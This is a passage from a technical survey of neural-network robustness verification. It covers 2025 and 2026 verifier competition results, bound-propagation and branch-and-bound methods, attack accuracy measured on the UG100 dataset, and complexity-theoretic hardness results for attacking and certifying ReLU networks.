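SobolBox, which entered the competition in 2025 and 2026, also doesn't use gradients. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, picks the regions with the most extreme outputs and refines them with general-purpose optimisers. In 2026 it found at least as many counterexamples (inputs that violate the property being checked, which for local robustness are adversarial examples) as SuperSimple, whose only attack is PGD, on six of the seven benchmarks where both tools have results. The exception was a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, on which SobolBox found 203 counterexamples and SuperSimple found all 662 that any tool found. SobolBox had its largest lead on 50 networks that encode satisfiable 3SAT formulas. There it switched to trying only zeros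 and ones as input values and found 49 counterexamples, while SuperSimple found 34. The implementation matters too, since n2v, another tool that uses PGD, found all 50.

SoundnessBench, another of the 2026 benchmarks, tests attacks more directly because it contains planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 instances, the runner-up Vibecheck for 39, and SuperSimple for none. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the network's design, deliberately or not, hides its adversarial examples.

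### Interval and linear bounds

An incomplete verifier computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the ball. If the upper end of the range for g is negative, the network is locally robust. If it is positive, the result is inconclusive, because the range may include values that no input in the ball produces.

Take the function y = |x₁ + x₂|, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the claim that y is at most 3. The claim is true, since the maximum is 2. As a ReLU network, with s = x₁ + x₂, the function is

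y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(−s).

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. The sum s lies between −2 and 2, and so does −s. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is greater than 3, the method fails to prove the claim. It treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could both be 2, although one of them is always 0.

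The same thing happens to the two-pixel classifier at (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.14. The network is robust there, because the pixels can differ by at most 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.5. But x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, so the interval bound on the "edge" score is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, which exceeds the threshold. At ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ can't be negative, so one ReLU is always active, the other always outputs 0, and the interval bound is exact. Verification papers call such ReLUs *stable*. The loss of precision comes from the unstable ones, which can be active or inactive depending on the input.

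A *linear relaxation* keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. Suppose that z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and let h = ReLU(z). On a graph, the smallest convex region that contains this piece of the function is a triangle with the sides

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the third side gives h₁ ≤ s/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ −s/2 + 1. Adding these inequalities cancels the terms in s and gives y ≤ 2. This proves the claim, and the bound is exact in this example.

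One can find the best bound under these constraints with a linear program, but that is slow for large networks. CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, uses one straight line above each ReLU and one below it, and substitutes the lines backwards from the output to the input. This requires little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well. The line above is the top side of the triangle. The line below can be h ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1 (this α has nothing to do with PGD's step size), and the choice can matter a lot. For the lower bound on y, the slopes α₁ and α₂ give

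y ≥ α₁s − α₂s ≥ −2|α₁ − α₂|.

Slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −2, while any two equal slopes give the correct minimum, 0. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to using gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines a complete verifier as one that either produces an input that violates the property or proves that none exists. To do this, the verifier must eventually reason about each unstable ReLU exactly.

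One way is to hand the network to a general solver as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it isn't, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints allow exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation. Solvers start from this relaxed problem and then fix the variables one at a time, so they need tight bounds l and u. If the only known bounds on s were −10 and 10, the triangles in the example would give y ≤ 10 instead of y ≤ 2. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore computes tight bounds for every ReLU first and then passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

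*Branch and bound* applies the same idea with faster bounds. The verifier keeps a list of unsolved cases, which at first contains only the whole ball. It takes a case and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property, it closes the case. If an attack finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the case in two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact answer, so the search always ends in principle.

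In the example, one split on the sign of s is enough even for interval bounds. If s ≥ 0, then h₁ = s, which is at most 2, and h₂ = 0. If s ≤ 0, the roles are reversed. Either way, y is at most 2. The verifier can also split an input. If x₁ ≥ 0, then s lies between −1 and 2, and interval bounds give y ≤ 2 + 1 = 3, which is just enough to prove the claim. The case x₁ ≤ 0 works the same way. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, the verifier that came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

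The number of cases can grow quickly when several of these functions share inputs. Soltanalian uses the same pair of ReLUs to write |xᵢ − xⱼ| and sums this term over the edges of a graph, where each node has one input between 0 and 1. The maximum of this sum is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are divided in two. Finding this number is the NP-hard problem MaxCut.

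For three nodes that are all connected to each other, the maximum is 2, since any division into two groups leaves at least one edge inside a group. Interval bounds give 6. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because it bounds each edge separately by 1. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the sum is at most 2.5. Splitting on the order of x₁ and x₂ leaves the bound at 3. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the verifier can next split on the order of x₁ and x₃. The bound falls to 2 when x₃ ≥ x₁, which finishes that case, but stays at 3 when x₁ ≥ x₃, so that case needs a third split. The case x₂ ≥ x₁ is symmetric, so the whole proof takes five splits and ends with six cases.

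Much of the recent progress in complete verification comes from closing cases earlier. α,β-CROWN includes the split constraints in its fast bounds by giving each one an adjustable weight (the "β" in its name). It also adds linear constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out parts of the relaxation. NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of ReLU states turns out to be impossible, it records the reason so that it doesn't explore the same conflict again.

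### How far attacks are from the exact answer

One can use a complete verifier to measure how good attacks are, at least on networks small enough for the verifier to finish. Marro and Lombardi did this in an experiment that produced the public dataset UG100. For each input, they compared the exact minimum L∞ distance to an adversarial example with the smallest distance that any attack found.

Marro and Lombardi used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). For each, they trained three architectures in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples found by PGD, and on such examples while also using a method that makes more ReLUs stable and removes small weights. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. The attacks were PGD, five other published methods and random noise. MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer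 programming, computed the exact distances. After removing inputs on which MIPVerify crashed, they had 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR10 images.

They ran the attacks with a "strong" setting, which used up to 5,000 iterations for most methods, and with a faster "balanced" setting, which mostly used 100 or 200. The table gives averages over the nine networks for each dataset.

| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR10, strong | CIFAR10, balanced |
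|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack distance above the exact minimum | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Inputs with a gap below 1/255 | 79.81% | 77.78% | 98.40% | 98.74% |
| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The gap of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. R² measures how well a straight line predicts the exact distance from the attack's distance, and 1 is a perfect fit. Values this high mean the attacks overestimate the distance by a fairly predictable amount.

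For a fixed ε, an attack with an error of 5% gives the wrong answer only if the true distance is just below ε, between about 0.095 and 0.1 when ε = 0.1. The errors varied between networks, though, from 0.26% to 8.76% under the strong setting. For all six architectures, the version trained on adversarial examples had a larger error than the normally trained version. The worst case was an adversarially trained MNIST network on which fewer than half of the gaps were below 1/255. Attacks may therefore overstate the robustness of the networks that engineers have tried to make robust.

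The exact distances, the strong attacks and the test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The balanced attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer with six processor cores and a consumer graphics card. The ratio in core-hours is roughly 900 to 1, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first includes the strong attacks and the second leaves out the work of the graphics card.

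Marro and Lombardi's accuracy figures also exclude the cases where MIPVerify failed to establish the optimum, which were 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR10. MIPVerify had up to two hours for each main run, and started from the attack's distance to save time. It solved every case on the smallest CIFAR10 architecture, but only 56% on a CIFAR10 network with 11,330 parameters. Nobody knows how close the attacks came to the optimum in the excluded cases, and inputs that are hard for the solver could be hard for attacks too.

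Marro and Lombardi introduced a second selection effect before the experiment began by spending about four months choosing networks that were both reasonably accurate and solvable by MIPVerify. The CIFAR10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of test images correctly. UG100 is good evidence that attacks come close to the optimum on small, ordinarily built networks, but it doesn't cover large networks or ones whose adversarial examples are hard to find.

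### What verifiers can solve

The 2026 competition covered much larger networks. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, drawn from 24 benchmarks. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, and Vibecheck solved 3,108, or 92%. PyRAT came next with 79%, followed by NeuralSAT with 78%. SuperSimple solved 46%.

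These totals depend heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the instances came from the sentence-classifier benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share drops to 91%. The table shows how much the results vary. Where Ladner and colleagues give only a total time for a benchmark, the table lists the average time per instance as the limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
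|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 76% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 49% |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 s | 100% | 65% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 62% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 80% | 17% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 89% | 18% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 100% | 0% |

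The largest network, VGG-16, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so most of its 138 million parameters have little effect on the difficulty. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, by contrast, exclude images that a simple bound could certify, so tools score lower on them than they would on randomly chosen images.

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, when solving one of these instances took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of about two minutes per instance.

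Four tools also solved all 100 of the encoded 3SAT formulas, half of which are satisfiable. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for modern logic solvers. Among the weaker tools, NNV and n2v found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, and ACT proved only one.

The same pattern appears across the whole track. α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. The removal of easily certified images exaggerates this difference, but it fits many engineers' experience that simple methods work well for attacking networks, while proving robustness takes much more sophisticated software.

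A better estimate of how often a verifier runs out of time comes from a benchmark that the competition's organisers built from certifiably robust image classifiers. To build it, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or about 5%. It would probably time out more often on networks of the same size that hadn't been through certified training, which makes verification easier.

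Verifier timeouts can obscure which of two networks is more robust. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard architecture had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% timeouts, and a wider one had 60.28% with 14.33% timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would be the more robust one.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

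A verifier can also be wrong. The competition takes away 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026 the organisers penalised α,β-CROWN once, NeuralSAT 94 times and nnenum, an older verifier, 58 times. A newcomer, Agate, received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include both false claims of robustness and missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how often a tool certified a network that wasn't robust.

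Some of the disagreement comes from floating-point rounding. In 32-bit numbers, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if one works from left to right, but 1 if one subtracts first. Different processors add the terms of a network layer in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the same input. If an input lies very close to the decision boundary, its label can depend on the hardware.

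This affected the 2025 competition, in which α,β-CROWN also came first, with 2,575 instances solved on a smaller set of 16 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, which turned more claims of robustness into errors:

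| Tool | Incorrect answers, exact check | Incorrect answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox sometimes claims that a property holds after only sampling the network's outputs, and its developer describes these claims as unsound. The other tools' results changed only because of the checking rule.

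Under a compromise the organisers adopted for 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool that claimed the property holds. This avoids penalising correct proofs because of rounding, but it doesn't make the proofs exact. Most verifiers analyse a network in real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. PyRAT's bounds do account for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

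The competition detects a false claim of robustness only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On the benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a valid counterexample. It came tenth overall and was penalized on two other benchmarks. Its result on the vision transformers may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that this version may not expose unsound verifiers.

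Independent checks matter more as verifiers become more complex and easier to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used an AI coding tool to write Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months, and it came second in the main track with no penalties. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every claim of robustness to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

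## When attacking and certifying stay hard, and when they become easy

The proof that the attack problem is NP-complete uses networks with several layers of ReLUs, one input for every variable of a formula, and weights with exact values. The theorem also concerns solving the problem exactly. Relaxing one of these conditions usually leaves the problem hard in the worst case, but a few restricted versions become easy.

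### One hidden layer

A classifier with no hidden layer compares linear functions of the input, so an attacker can find the best perturbation one coordinate at a time. Adding one hidden layer makes the general problem hard. Sälzer and Lange proved that deciding whether some input satisfies linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also proved NP-hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), so coarsely rounding the weights doesn't remove the difficulty.

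An attacker only has to push a score past a threshold, which is a weaker demand than hitting an exact output value. Soltanalian gives a network with one hidden layer for which this is hard too. Each variable of a 3SAT formula is an input x between 0 and 1. The literal a has the value ℓ = x, and its negation has the value ℓ = 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ uses four ReLUs:

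2·ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + 2·ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + 2·ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½) − ReLU(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 1).

(Soltanalian divides everything by 3, which keeps all the weights between −1 and 1.) If every input is 0 or 1 and k of the literals are true, the first three terms add up to k. The last term subtracts k − 1 if k is at least 1, and nothing otherwise, so the clause contributes 1 if true and 0 if false.

Fractional inputs don't help the attacker. Let δ be the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then 2·ReLU(ℓ − ½) always equals ℓ − δ, and the value of the clause simplifies to

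min(1, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃).

Wurm's rounding argument therefore works here too. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals had the value ℓ = δ, so the clause contributed at most 0. No clause contributes more than 1.

The inputs with all coordinates between 0 and 1 form the ball of radius ½ around (½, …, ½). At the center, each clause has the value −½. If the label changes when the clause values sum to more than m − ½, where m is the number of clauses, an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Attacking networks with one hidden layer is therefore NP-hard, and certifying them is coNP-hard.

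### Approximate answers

Even approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example can be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest L¹ distance to an adversarial example within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9. Their proof encodes the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every element of a collection.

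If a network might have no adversarial example, approximating the distance to the nearest one is hard for any finite factor. The network Wurm builds from an unsatisfiable formula assigns the same label at every distance from the centre, so even an algorithm that estimated the distance to within a factor of a million would determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

Trained networks are much easier than this worst case. On small MNIST networks, the fast lower bounds of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of 2 or 3 of the exact distance, and the strong attacks in Marro and Lombardi's experiment overestimated it by only 2% to 4% on average. These results don't contradict the theorem of Weng and colleagues, which only rules out a guarantee that covers every network.

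Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's highest output on the ball within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The clause network above shows why. Subtracting m − 1 from its total makes the maximum 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if it isn't. An algorithm that always finds an input scoring at least a hundredth of a positive maximum would therefore find a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

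A certificate can also come from the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. For the two-pixel classifier, changing each pixel by at most ε changes |x₁ − x₂| by at most 2ε, so the constant is 2 in the L∞ norm. At (0.6, 0.4) the label "flat" leads by 0.3, so no change smaller than 0.3/2 = 0.15 can overturn it. This bound is exact here, but in general it can be too low, because the steepest slope may lie far from the input.

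The Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. Froese and colleagues extended earlier results to show that finding it exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, for every Lᵖ norm. With two hidden layers, approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also found that it can be computed in polynomial time in the L¹ norm for *input-convex* networks, which can compute only convex functions. Fast verifiers for general networks use upper bounds on the constant, with no guarantee of how loose those bounds are.

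### Few inputs

The reductions from 3SAT give the network one input per variable. Some real networks have far fewer inputs than ReLUs, which makes most activation patterns impossible.

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. The 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so an algorithm can list the pieces and solve one linear program on each, instead of considering all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. With d inputs and n ReLUs, the layer creates on the order of nᵈ pieces, and each further hidden layer of the same width can cut every piece into another nᵈ. For h hidden layers, Froese and colleagues use this in an exact algorithm that takes time n^(hd), multiplied by a polynomial in the length N of the network's description. This is polynomial if the number of inputs and the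 depth are both fixed.

In practice the exponent soon becomes too large. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty hyperplanes cut five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces, so the bound for six layers is about 10³⁸. Modern verifiers can handle these networks because they rule out large groups of pieces at once.

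A better kind of algorithm would take time f(d)·Nᶜ, where f can be any function but the exponent c is the same for every d. With N = 1,000, each additional input makes an algorithm that runs in time Nᵈ take 1,000 times as long, but one that runs in time 2ᵈ·N² only twice as long. Problems with such an algorithm are *fixed-parameter tractable* and form the class **FPT**.

The standard evidence that a problem lies outside FPT is a reduction from Clique, which asks whether a graph with n nodes contains k nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every set of k nodes takes about nᵏ time, and nobody knows an algorithm that keeps k out of the exponent of n. A problem is **W[1]-hard** if an FPT algorithm for it would give one for Clique. The reduction must keep the parameter small, so the network can't have one input for each node of the graph.

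Froese and colleagues managed to use only one input for each of the k nodes in the clique. They start from a version of Clique in which the nodes have k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Suppose there are three colours and two nodes of each. The reduction gives the nodes the numbers 1 and 2 (red), 4 and 8 (green), and 13 and 21 (blue), chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The network has three inputs, and the value of each input selects a node of one colour:

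- For each node, three ReLUs produce a narrow spike of height 1 when the input for its colour is close to the node's number.
- For each edge, three ReLUs produce a spike of height 1 when the sum of two inputs is close to the sum of the numbers at the edge's ends.

If edges join 1 to 4, 4 to 13, and 1 to 13, the input (1, 4, 13) lies on three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. Without the edge from 1 to 13, the output never exceeds 5. Subtracting 5 from the output therefore gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has the required clique. All the numbers lie within 21 of 0, and the new network's output at the origin is negative, so an attack within a ball of radius 21 around the origin can succeed exactly when the clique exists.

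Attacking a network with one hidden layer is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Depth makes the problem harder. The class W[h] is defined by circuits in which each path from an input to the output has at most h gates with three or more inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with h hidden layers has a positive output is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. In the proof for deeper networks, the k inputs specify which k variables are true, and the hidden layers evaluate a formula on them.

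If the depth is unlimited, the question is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. A deep network can extract many binary digits from one number, so a single input can encode a long list of true-or-false variables. Having few inputs makes the question easier only when the network is also shallow, and image classifiers have many inputs and many layers.

### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks so far depend on carefully chosen weights. If their difficulty came from exact coincidences, such as many ReLUs switching at the same point, a little random noise on the weights would remove it. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that its expected running time is polynomial once small random noise is added to the numbers in the problem. Their approach, called *smoothed analysis*,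 lets an adversary choose the problem and then averages the running time over the noise.

Soltanalian proved that noise does not make complete verification easy in the same way. An adversary chooses a network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), is clipped to the interval from −2 to 2, and is rounded to a fixed number of bits.

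The proof needs a larger gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas than 3SAT gives by itself. In the one-hidden-layer network, in Soltanalian's scaling, each satisfied clause adds ⅓ to the score. A formula with only one unsatisfied clause would thus miss the top score by ⅓, while the combined effect of noise on up to 14m + 4 parameters grows with m. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem that Håstad published in 2001. Even if every formula is either satisfiable or leaves at least a tenth of its clauses unsatisfied under every assignment, it is NP-hard to tell which. The argument then runs as follows:

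1. If the formula is satisfiable, the network's maximum is m/3. Otherwise it is at most m/3 − m/30. A threshold halfway between these values, at 19m/60, leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.
2. A change in one parameter changes the output by at most twice as much, and often by less. If all the parameters change by the same amount, the output at any input changes by at most 23m times that amount.
3. The average size of the Gaussian noise is about 0.8σ, so the total effect has an expected bound of about 0.009m. The margin is about 0.017m.
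4. The noise terms are independent, so their total rarely strays far from its average. The answer for the noisy network is the same as for the original with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

Suppose a complete verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits and 1/σ, whatever network the adversary chose. Then one could decide satisfiability by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier for up to 100 times its expected time. If the formula is copied until it has at least 64 clauses, the noise changes the answer with probability below 0.04%. The time limit and the approximate sampling of the noise each add at most 1% to the probability of error. Every problem in NP would therefore be in **BPP**, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. Most theorists consider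 that about as unlikely as P = NP.

Soltanalian's numerical experiments illustrate why the large gap matters. They use copies of the formula with all eight clauses on three variables and track the noise level up to which the proof's bound guarantees the answer half of the time. As the number of copies grows from one to 128, this level stays near 0.0011 if every copy contains an unsatisfied clause, but falls from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one copy does. The proof therefore can't extend hardness to noisy networks if the difficulty lies in a single clause.

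The theorem still concerns networks that an adversary chose before noise was added to the weights, and the noise doesn't change the inputs or the threshold. Training could produce networks with more helpful structure, such as few unstable ReLUs. To guarantee fast verification, an engineer has to show that such structure is present, because random variation in the weights isn't enough.

### Quadratic classifiers and random inputs

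Other positive results change the type of classifier or what counts as a successful attack. A *degree-2 polynomial threshold function* labels an input by whether a quadratic polynomial of its coordinates is positive. Attacking it is easy in a Euclidean ball, because known algorithms can maximise a quadratic there in polynomial time, but NP-hard in the L∞ norm, where the ball is a cube. Over the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges of a graph reaches its maximum at a point where every coordinate is 0 or 1, and that maximum is the answer to MaxCut.

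*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an efficient attack for the L∞ case with a weaker guarantee. If there is an adversarial example within distance ε, the attack finds one within a distance of order √(log d)·ε, where d is the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel image, √(ln d) is about 2.6, so the guaranteed distance is about 2.6ε times a constant.

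The method solves a *semidefinite program*, a relaxation that replaces each coordinate's change with a vector of length at most ε. If the relaxed maximum is too low to change the label, the classifier is robust at ε. Otherwise, the method uses the vectors to draw a random Gaussian change for each coordinate. On average, these changes raise the polynomial to the relaxed maximum, and the largest of the d changes is rarely much more than √(log d) times ε. The method therefore either certifies robustness at ε or finds an adversarial example in a somewhat larger ball, in which case the original ball may or may not contain one too.

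Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that a defender cannot rely on adversarial examples being hard to find when inputs come from a *product distribution*, in which the coordinates are random and independent. If the classifier mislabels a constant share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attack can start from almost any random input and reach a mislabelled one by changing on the order of √d coordinates. The attack needs no knowledge of how the classifier works.

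The result relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If a classifier with a million independent inputs is wrong on 1% of the distribution, McDiarmid's inequality implies that 99% of inputs lie within about 3,035 coordinate changes (0.3% of the coordinates) of an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find errors at distances of this order efficiently. Their attack goes through the coordinates in turn, uses random samples to estimate how likely the input is to end in an error, and changes a coordinate when this raises the estimate enough.

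This attack doesn't contradict the NP-completeness result, because it may fail on some inputs and has a large budget. The budget limits how many coordinates change but not how much each one changes, so the altered input can lie far outside a small L∞ ball. The attack also aims for an input that the classifier gets wrong, rather than for any change of label. Real images don't come from a product distribution, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Even so, the theorem is a warning to defenders that a worst-case hardness result doesn't protect a classifier on typical inputs.

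### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some of the claims about verification assumed more than P ≠ NP. The strongest relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the hypothesis in October 2026, Anthropic's under the title *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports the same running time for both algorithms. NP-hardness results are unaffected, because they never depended on how much more than polynomial time 3SAT takes.

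The main result undermined in this area is the claim by Froese and colleagues that listing all the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method. Their paper, last revised in September 2026, derived this claim from the hypothesis. In the table, d is the number of inputs, N is the length of the network's description, and o(d) is any function that grows more slowly than d.

| What the result rules out | Assumption | Status |
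|---|---|---|
| A polynomial-time attack on every network with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | stands |
| An attack in time f(d)·Nᶜ, for a fixed c | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| An attack in time f(d)·N^(o(d)), at any fixed depth | Exponential Time Hypothesis | no longer supported |
| A complete verifier with polynomial expected time under weight noise | NP not contained in BPP | stands |

A similar bound for networks with a fixed number of inputs and growing depth also relied on the refuted hypothesis, so it is no longer supported. An algorithm that takes time N^√d, for example, would have contradicted the hypothesis but is compatible with FPT ≠ W[1]. Nobody has found such an algorithm for ReLU networks, and the refutation doesn't give one.

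FPT ≠ W[1] is still an open conjecture, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses it to rebuild several bounds that had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its failure removes one reason to believe the conjecture but does not show that the two classes are equal. The failure does show that FPT contains M[1], a class inside W[1], which makes the conjecture look somewhat less secure.

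Stefan Szeider has proposed a replacement assumption about graphs whose nodes form a grid with k rows and k columns. The assumption is that finding a clique with one node from each row takes time 2^(c·k log k) for some constant c > 0, which is close to the time needed to try every choice. Molter reports that this would again rule out algorithms for Clique in time f(k)·n^(o(k)). The reduction of Froese and colleagues needs only one input per clique node, so their bound in the number of inputs would also hold again.

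For networks with many inputs, Brunner and colleagues recommend an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides every formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1−δ)), for any fixed δ > 0. The new algorithms don't save enough time to contradict it. Wurm's reduction produces a network whose size is proportional to the formula's. If the hypothesis is true, a rule that Brunner and colleagues prove for such reductions implies that the attack problem also needs nearly exponential time in the size of the network.

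It is unclear whether the new algorithms speed up attacks, even in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes an obstacle for graph problems whose solutions must be connected. Natural translations of these problems into 3SAT use about n log n variables, and the extra log n factor more than cancels the speedup. The same obstacle seems to apply to ReLU networks, because a formula that adds up n numbers has to represent about log n additional binary digits.

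Practical verifiers have even less to gain. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for general 3SAT formulas, the family of algorithms it studies would not overtake the best earlier method below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

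## Why finding robust parameters is Σ₂ᵖ-complete

A defender who trains a network can choose its parameters, while an attacker must take them as given. This freedom helps the defender but makes the defender's problem harder to decide, because showing that no robust choice exists means ruling out every allowed parameter setting, and each may fail on a different input.

### The statement of the theorem

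Write v(θ) = 1 if the validity test accepts the parameters θ. The robust training problem then asks whether

∃θ: v(θ) = 1 **and** ∀x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).

Marro and Lombardi state in Theorem 3.7 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, finite-precision inputs and the L∞ norm, if v runs in polynomial time.

The proof would fail with the "implies" in the printed formula. Only zeros and ones are valid parameters in the proof, so θ = 2 would satisfy the implication automatically and make every instance a yes. The proof's key lemma uses "and" instead, starting from a θ that is both valid and robust. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022), an earlier thesis with the same reduction, avoids the problem by letting θ range only over valid settings.

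### Membership in Σ₂ᵖ

Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "there is a y such that, for all z, a quick check passes". The training problem has this form, with the parameter setting θ as y and the altered input x′ as z. The check passes if θ is valid and either x′ lies outside the ball or f_θ gives x′ and x the same label. The check requires one run of the validity test, one distance measurement and two runs of the network.

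Marro and Lombardi's version of the check mistakenly requires x′ to lie inside the ball, when it should ignore points outside it. Since z ranges over all inputs, any point outside the ball would make every network fail the check.

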